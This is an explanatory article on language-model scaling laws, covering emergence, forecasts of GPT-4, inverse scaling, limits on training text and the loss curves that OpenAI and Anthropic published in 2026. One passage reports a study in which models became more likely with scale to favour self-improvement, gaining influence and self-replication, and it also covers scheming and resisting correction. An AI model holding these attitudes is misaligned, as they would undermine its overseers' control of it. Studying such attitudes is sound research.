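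On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose almost linearly as the loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. Loss also measures how tightly a model can compress text, so models that compressed text better scored higher on these benchmarks.

The other four datasets were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages. All three models did no better than guessing on these until their loss, measured on this team's text and tokenizer, fell to about 2.2, and they improved from there. For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but they pointed out that this need not mean progress on the task. With four options, a model that is only guessing can improve its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by spreading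 its probability evenly instead of putting it all on a random option.

So a strict measure cannot be the whole explanation. The format of the questions may be part of it. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that scale explained only 28% of the variation in MMLU loss when models had to answer with a letter. It explained 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the option, and the best accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps the threshold on MMLU is partly due to models learning to use the letters. This could not explain the results on GSM8K, where models write out their answers, though an exact-match score may again hide gradual gains there.

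Chance in training also affects measured abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. The models' results fell into two clusters, even when measured continuously by the highest loss on any token of the answer. A chart with one training run per model size could therefore show a jump only because one run landed in the better-performing cluster.

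According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. They still cannot say which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism.

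### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, using a power law, with a floor, that it had fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was very close to the actual loss.

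The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions and a program checks whether they work. Here OpenAI fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^−k

which is the relation that follows from Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation if the loss is a power law. The models in this fit had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

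These forecasts span an unusually large gap in compute, but OpenAI gave no numerical error for either. The formula also works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally, so researchers cannot use it to predict when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

OpenAI named one task, Hindsight Neglect, as an example of what it still found hard to predict. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which models get worse as they grow, as GPT-3 had on TruthfulQA. *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers' paper, describes 99 submissions, tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the criteria for the second prizes or the grand prize of $100,000. People found the winning tasks easy, and agreed with the intended answers at least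 98% of the time. The organisers proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Repeat a sentence without correcting its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | Given "if P then Q" and "not Q", conclude that P is false |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a question that the word "not" has reversed |
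| The examples in the prompt are misleading | Judge whether a bet was wise when every wise bet in the examples also happened to win |

The last of these, Hindsight Neglect, gives the model examples followed by a question about a bad bet that paid off or a good one that lost. A model that has learned the wrong rule from the examples judges the bet by its outcome. Larger GPT-3 models did this more often than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

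*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already reported such reversals in PaLM. The largest PaLM used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. With it included, six of the 11 tasks showed a U-shaped curve, where scores fell and then recovered as models grew, while one task improved steadily and four still got worse. The team suggested, but did not test, that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting task, and large models ignore it and do the real one.

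The recovery was often only partial. On several tasks, the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest, and on the negated questions even the best model was close to chance. One example in the prompt made the four remaining curves flat or U-shaped. When the prompt also included worked steps, PaLM models of all sizes scored nearly 100% on the "if P then Q" task. *Inverse Scaling* reports a reversal in the other direction, in which resistance to instructions hidden in a text first improved with scale and then got worse. A trend among small models therefore may not predict even the direction of the trend among larger ones.

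Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark, in four model families with up to 405 billion parameters. The paper calls the effect very large, but measuring it on problems selected because larger models failed them exaggerates its size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason.

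### Forecasting benchmark scores

Many forecasters first predict a model's loss on the correct answers from its training compute, then convert that loss into accuracy with a second curve, usually S-shaped. Meta used this method for Llama 3. Forecasters can fit the second curve to models that other developers have released, so this step does not require new training runs. Researchers call such a fit an observational scaling law, an approach dating from 2024. Held and colleagues fitted both curves to their own models and found that the second also matched released models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

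Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which replaces the accuracy with its square root. A model family that starts at 0.4% would go to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases. The same formula describes the whole curve, even though it looks like a sudden jump followed by a plateau.

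The team at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test on which the models scored low, an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the actual score. A more flexible curve with a bend had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

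Krajewski and colleagues also compared their formula with two versions of the two-step method. The two-step versions often fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones worse, apparently because the errors of the first step grew in the second.

Their formula has a restriction similar to OpenAI's. They fitted it only to scores at least five points above guessing, so it is little help in predicting when an ability will first appear. The formula also depends on the training data. When they trained the same kind of model on C4, a set of ordinary web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, whatever the formula fitted to the other data would have predicted.

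In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to learn the shape of the curves instead of choosing a formula themselves. They trained it on 9,504 curves of accuracy over time from 144 public training runs. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probabilities that model gives to individual tokens of a test text, because average loss can hide differences between models. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 2.0 points across 66 tasks. Predictions from S-shaped curves were off by 3.6 points, even though they used the true loss from later in the run.

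The network also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The range that should have contained 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%. The network correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, so errors of two points still lead to many wrong choices between similar models.

| Forecast | How far it reached | Average error |
|---|---|---|
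| Krajewski and colleagues, direct power law | up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5–2.0 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two steps | up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4–4.7 points |
| Hu and colleagues, neural network | from the first 20% of a run to the rest | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues, S-shaped curve with the true loss | the same | 3.6 points |

The last two rows cover forecasts for training runs already under way, which are easier to make than forecasts for a larger model before its training starts. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4 went much further beyond the data than any of these tests.

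### Abilities that improve at different rates

An accurate forecast of an average can still be wrong about its parts. Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three datasets, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations each, and measured how the ratio of two losses changes with compute:

loss on group A / loss on group B = γC^δ

If δ is negative, group A is catching up, and if it is positive, A is falling behind, even though both losses are shrinking.

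As compute increased, gaps between school and university subjects mostly closed. For models trained on text rich in scientific papers and legal documents, loss on MMLU's humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics at the smallest compute budget, but all subjects were within 5% of each other at the largest. Varieties of English did not converge this way. Compared with American English, models improved faster on Canadian English, at about the same rate on Singaporean English and more slowly on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. For Nigerian English, the relative gap grew by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country when researchers collected the test texts. This suggests that the amount of training text matters,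 though the speaker numbers were only estimates. Increasing model size changed the gaps, but training a model of fixed size on more tokens had almost no effect on them.

The team also used 154 sets of questions published by Anthropic to measure the probability that models assigned to answers expressing risky attitudes. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with scale. The probability of answers that favoured scheming changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and answers that favoured resisting correction stayed about as likely or became less likely. The flat curves are weak evidence about how a large model would behave, because the largest of these models used about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute and choosing an answer is very different from acting on it.

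## Scaling when text runs short, 2023–2026

Under the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI, training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Under the rule, that requires slightly more than twice as much text each year. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, probably in part because many developers train models on more text than the rule prescribes, but the web grows far more slowly.

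### How much usable text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public text written by people. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

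They then adjusted this figure for quality and repetition. Experiments with filters suggested that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. But training on the same text several times can still be useful, which increases the effective supply by up to five times. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

If trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), with a median of 2028. Training on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter would bring the date forward to 2027. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the same range for the stock and wrote that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

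The date when training text runs out is less uncertain than the size of the stock of text, because demand grows exponentially. If training sets grew 2.7-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 100 trillion in about 2026 and 1,000 trillion in about 2028. A tenfold error in the estimated stock therefore moves the date by little more than two years.

In an earlier version of the forecast, published in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had counted about 10 trillion tokens, half of them from books, papers and similar collections. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than such collections, and that repeating text did little harm. As of January 2026, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training sets typically held between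 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, well short of the estimated stock, but some leading companies do not disclose how much text they use.

Developers can also look beyond public text. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps as much text as the indexed web, but training on them would violate users' privacy. Images, audio and video might increase the stock of training data tenfold or more if models learn as much from them as from text. Models can also generate training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Such text works well where a program can check it, as in mathematics and code. In other areas the evidence was mixed, and when models are trained repeatedly on their own output, that output can become more uniform and less realistic.

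A developer who runs out of text can still enlarge the model, but the benefit is limited under the Chinchilla law. At the compute-optimal point, limited model size and limited text contribute about equally to the avoidable loss, so even an infinitely large model would only halve it. Increasing model size and text together would achieve the same reduction with roughly 50 times the compute, or about 100 times by Villalobos and colleagues' calculation.

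### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much performance models lose when their training text is repeated. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on text from web pages. In one set of experiments, models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens, but some were given only new text while others made several passes over a smaller collection.

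They assumed that each further pass teaches a model a fixed fraction less than the one before. The values of the passes then form a geometric series, which they approximated as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as all those passes, including the first. The fitted constant R* is 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. D′ cannot exceed 16.4 times U, however often a model reads the text.

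For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, the last two columns show how much the limited text adds to the loss, calculated with the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for these web pages.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Added loss, repeated text | Added loss, all fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.124 | 0.120 |
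| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 | 0.053 |

Training for four passes over the same text gives nearly all the benefit of one pass over four times as much text. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes 2.5 times the compute and lowers the loss by only 0.01.

In direct measurements, models trained on the same text a few times performed nearly as well as models trained on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Four passes also made no significant difference on 19 language tasks. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on these tasks either, so Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that combining code with repetition could provide eight times as many training tokens as the text alone.

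Developers can repeat a small collection of text more times when it is only part of the training data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, which reports more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, found that models could reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture was generic. This matters for small languages and specialised subjects, where text is scarce.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

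In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the loss worse because the models overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not help with new text.

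Much stronger regularisation, which limits overfitting, solved this problem. The best setting for weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, was 30 times the standard value. With it, the loss kept falling as a power law in model size.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, lowered the loss further. If one model gives the correct next token a probability of 60% and another gives it 20%, their losses are 0.51 and 1.61, an average of 1.06. The averaged probability is 40%, which gives a loss of 0.92. An ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes.

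Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary approach would need more than five times as much text to match their best combination. But this estimate compares the limits of fitted curves, which no finite model reaches. Their experiments also used only about 1/75,000 of the text used to train Llama 3.

### When another pass does harm

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for overfitting. Its simplest version is

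L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, but each repeat also adds to the penalty in the fourth term. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or the text is half as long. In a more flexible version of the formula, which fitted better, the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats.

This law favours larger models and fewer passes, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into more passes. To test the advice, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

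| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

They traced the disagreement to the constants in the older formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from DeepMind's runs, and the constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and with them the older formula also favoured larger models. The poor fit makes the exact figures in the worked example less reliable, but it does not affect the measured 0.5% increase in loss from four passes.

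Even with the new law, extra compute stopped helping at standard weight decay. When the budget for 500 million tokens rose to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the law's predicted optimum was 5 billion parameters and two passes, but perplexity worsened to 18.2. With ten times the weight decay, the predicted optimum was half as many parameters and four passes, and perplexity was 16.6. The stronger weight decay cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, though it raised the loss for models trained on the text only once.

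Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over the data. The successful 2.2-billion-parameter model was only slightly beyond that range. They warn that the exponents may not hold for the largest models.

### Joining the two limits

In July 2026, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, proposed one law for training limited by compute and training limited by text:

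L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is now the fresh text, and D′ is the text that a developer derives from it by repeating or paraphrasing it. The coefficient η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it is equally useful. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla law when there is no derived text, and gives the lowest loss a model of that size can reach on a fixed collection when derived text is unlimited.

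For repetition, the law has the same form as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, except that R* depends on the model and the amount of text:

R* ≈ 56,000 × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

Larger models therefore gain less from repetition. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repeating a text without limit helps a model with 50 million parameters at most as much as about 12 times that amount of fresh text would. The limit falls to 5 times for a model with 600 million parameters and, by extrapolation, to 2.5 times for one with 7 billion.

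Qin and colleagues conclude that four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained at around 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer. They also tested paraphrases written by a small language model. These helped small models trained on little text, but they extrapolate that paraphrasing gives no benefit to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

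The largest model they trained had 600 million parameters, so this advice is for models five to twelve times larger than any they tested. It may be too pessimistic. The constants predict that four passes would raise the loss of Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model by about 2%, four times the increase Muennighoff and colleagues measured. The studies used different web pages and tokenizers, which could account for some of the difference.

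### Models with a quadrillion parameters

The boldest extrapolation comes from the company Q Labs. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarise a paper that Baron and others published in October. They keep the overfitting penalty and subtract a term for the benefit of an ensemble with M members:

F / (N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

In this formula, R is the total number of passes, including the first. The term is zero for a single model and rises towards a ceiling as the ensemble grows. Some members need no extra training compute, because the team saves copies of a model at several points in one run and averages their predictions. The team makes the copies differ by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in the second half of training. This approach comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026).

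Earlier scaling laws kept weight decay fixed as models grew. Vegesna and colleagues found that the best weight decay rises steeply with model size and the number of passes over the text, and fitted a formula for it. With weight decay set this way, models trained on a fixed text reached lower loss as compute increased, and the best use of the added compute was a larger model, more passes and a larger ensemble.

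The Chinchilla rule gives a recommended size of 250 billion parameters for 5 trillion tokens. At 10²⁹ operations, the new law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters, or nearly two quadrillion. That total is for an ensemble, so no single network would be that large.

The team tested its formula for the training settings at 16 times the compute of the runs used to derive it, and the loss was within 0.01 nats of the best. That is a good result, but 10²⁹ operations is over 300,000 times GPT-3's training compute, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that level only around 2030. The recommendation also leaves out the compute needed to use the models. The whole ensemble would need about 25,000 times as many operations per token as Chinchilla. Training one smaller model to imitate the ensemble could reduce this, and Kim and colleagues kept most of their gains that way with 200 million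 tokens.

### Better text or better models?

Developers who cannot find more text can still choose better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han measured how much this has helped since GPT-2. They trained models by pairing public training sets from 2019 to 2025 with public model recipes from the same years. The training sets ranged from a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages to UltraFineWeb, a large web collection filtered by a classifier. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included changes to the architecture, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule.

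Because the models were trained on different texts, Patel and Han compared them by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, so a model trained on the 2019 data would need 12 times the compute to reach the same score. Better model recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were largely independent, and adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

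The largest runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and both results could change with scale. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so filtering probably helps them more. Strict filtering may leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements in model design were meant to make very large training runs possible, so small runs would not reveal that benefit. The choice of benchmarks may also favour data, since developers often select text that improves scores on such benchmarks. Patel and Han did not test text written by models.

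### How much text a person needs

People learn language from far less text than models do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that a college-age person has encountered about 350 million words, or about 440 million tokens. Chinchilla trained on about 3,200 times as many tokens, and Llama 3 on about 34,000 times as many.

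Vegesna and colleagues use a lower figure for people, 200 million tokens, and describe the gap as millionfold, though their example of a model trained on 30 trillion tokens gives a gap of 150,000-fold. They suspect that model size partly explains the gap. If each connection between brain cells counts as a parameter, a person has about 100 trillion parameters, or 500,000 per token, while a compute-optimal model has one per 20 tokens. The comparison is only suggestive, because a connection in the brain may do more or less than a parameter.

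Counting tokens also leaves out much of what people learn from. As *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* points out, people hear language in a rich setting, whereas a language model receives only the text. A child who hears "the cup fell" may also see it fall. Models also learn more facts and languages than any one person knows, so some of their extra text serves a different purpose.

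Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their experiments, the same amount that Vegesna and colleagues attribute to a person. They reduced the text needed by more than fivefold, which is a large saving for a change in training method but would close very little of a gap of several thousandfold or more.

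## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022–2026

By late 2024, many people in the field believed that pretraining had stalled, partly because they expected to run out of text. That November, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference a month later, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the stock of data was not. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

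OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many observers thought it confirmed the stall. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, show why. In the list that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 has 137.2 points, about 11 more than the original GPT-4. But o1 has 142.3, and OpenAI had released it two months before GPT-4.5, after training it to reason with reinforcement learning. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT less than six months after GPT-4.5's release, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

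Raschka disagreed throughout 2025, arguing that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. Outsiders could not settle the question because the leading companies kept their loss figures secret.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models, including one unreleased model. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI had tested them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

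| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | not released | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These perplexities are far below the 17.5 that GPT-2 scored on Wikipedia articles, partly because code is more predictable than prose. The small differences between models add up over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.761 gives the actual text a probability 1.6 million times as high as a model with a loss of 0.904 does.

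METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. The 7.1 ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

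The flat part of the curve partly supports the view that pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 had only about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall to 0.761 came with the models after GPT-5.5.

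But GPT-4.5 is also evidence against a stall. It had a clearly lower loss than any earlier OpenAI model in the table, so pretraining could still improve prediction in early 2025. OpenAI then went back to higher-loss base models for o3 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that the flat curve partly reflects what the company chose to release. Larger models take more compute to run, and reinforcement learning offered larger gains at the time. Sutskever's description fits OpenAI's products from 2023 to 2025 better than it fits the limits of pretraining.

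Capabilities did not follow the loss closely in either period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times as fast as before, but according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index.

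### Weak points in the data

OpenAI's test set is private, so nobody else can repeat the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

Ord also objected that the test consists of code. Developers have emphasized code more when training recent models, so the loss on code could fall quickly without a similar improvement in predicting other text. Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to avoid assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. Ivanov's results ease this concern somewhat. When he related the perplexity of open models to their scores on the capabilities index, it made little difference whether he used code, web pages or miscellaneous text. But he did not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has published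 no loss on ordinary prose that would address Ord's objection directly.

The change of tokenizer affects a different part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, and so a higher loss per token for equally good predictions. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch is less flat than it looks. The tokenizer change cannot explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after it.

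Some of the points are also not independent. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close that OpenAI probably built all three on the same base model or closely related ones. They show that OpenAI kept using one level of pretraining, but they are not three separate attempts to improve on it. The steep part is based on models spanning less than a year.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether the loss fell because the company used more compute or used it more efficiently. They also can't check whether GPT-4.5 did worse than the scaling laws predicted or matched their prediction of a small gain for a large increase in compute.

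### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 with the losses of Anthropic's models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The table gives figures reported by 机器之心, with the release date of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 corrected from September to 9 November 2026. The last column is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

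| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
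| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index treats each benchmark as a test question with its own difficulty and estimates each model's ability from that model's results. According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and too few models have results on both sets for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The two versions still agree fairly well on older models. GPT-4.5 scores about 137 on both, and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 146.8 on Epoch AI's.

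Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, from June 2024 to February 2025, but no break as sharp as OpenAI's. The released models give little support to 机器之心's description of the loss as turning steeply downwards in 2026. Their loss fell by 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by an average of 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and at a similar rate from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The 2026 rate is clearly higher only if the internal model from November is included, which brings it to about 0.043 a year.

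Percentage changes do not depend on the units, so they allow a rough comparison. Between March 2023 and the internal models of November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by 28% and OpenAI's by 20%. Anthropic did not necessarily make more progress, because the two test sets may differ in irreducible loss and the companies' starting models may have differed in strength. Neither curve shows a lasting plateau, and since the companies measured loss separately on different test sets, artefacts are unlikely to explain both declines.

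### Better methods and less compute than expected

Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that outsiders tended to overestimate the compute, and that in many cases the true figure was far below 10²⁶.

By the 6ND rule, training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. The Claude models below the limit therefore used at most 2.6 times as much, and some may have used less. Llama 3.1 405B has 127.7 points on Epoch AI's index, while the 2026 Claude models have 170 or more on Anthropic's version. The gap of over 40 points is much too large to be explained by differences between the two versions of the index.

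Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the basis of the Epoch index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would rise 36-fold in two years, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would match one of 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations using 2024 methods. Patel and Han measured a much slower improvement from better training text and model design, with efficiency nearly doubling each year. However, they trained only very small models and left out post-training, which also raises benchmark scores.

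Compute remains important despite efficiency gains. Anthropic's figure covers training a single model, and companies also need large amounts of compute for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning. Research into making training more efficient may itself have used much of the compute saved on a run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one run.

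California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for their strictest duties. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower such thresholds to 10²⁵.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

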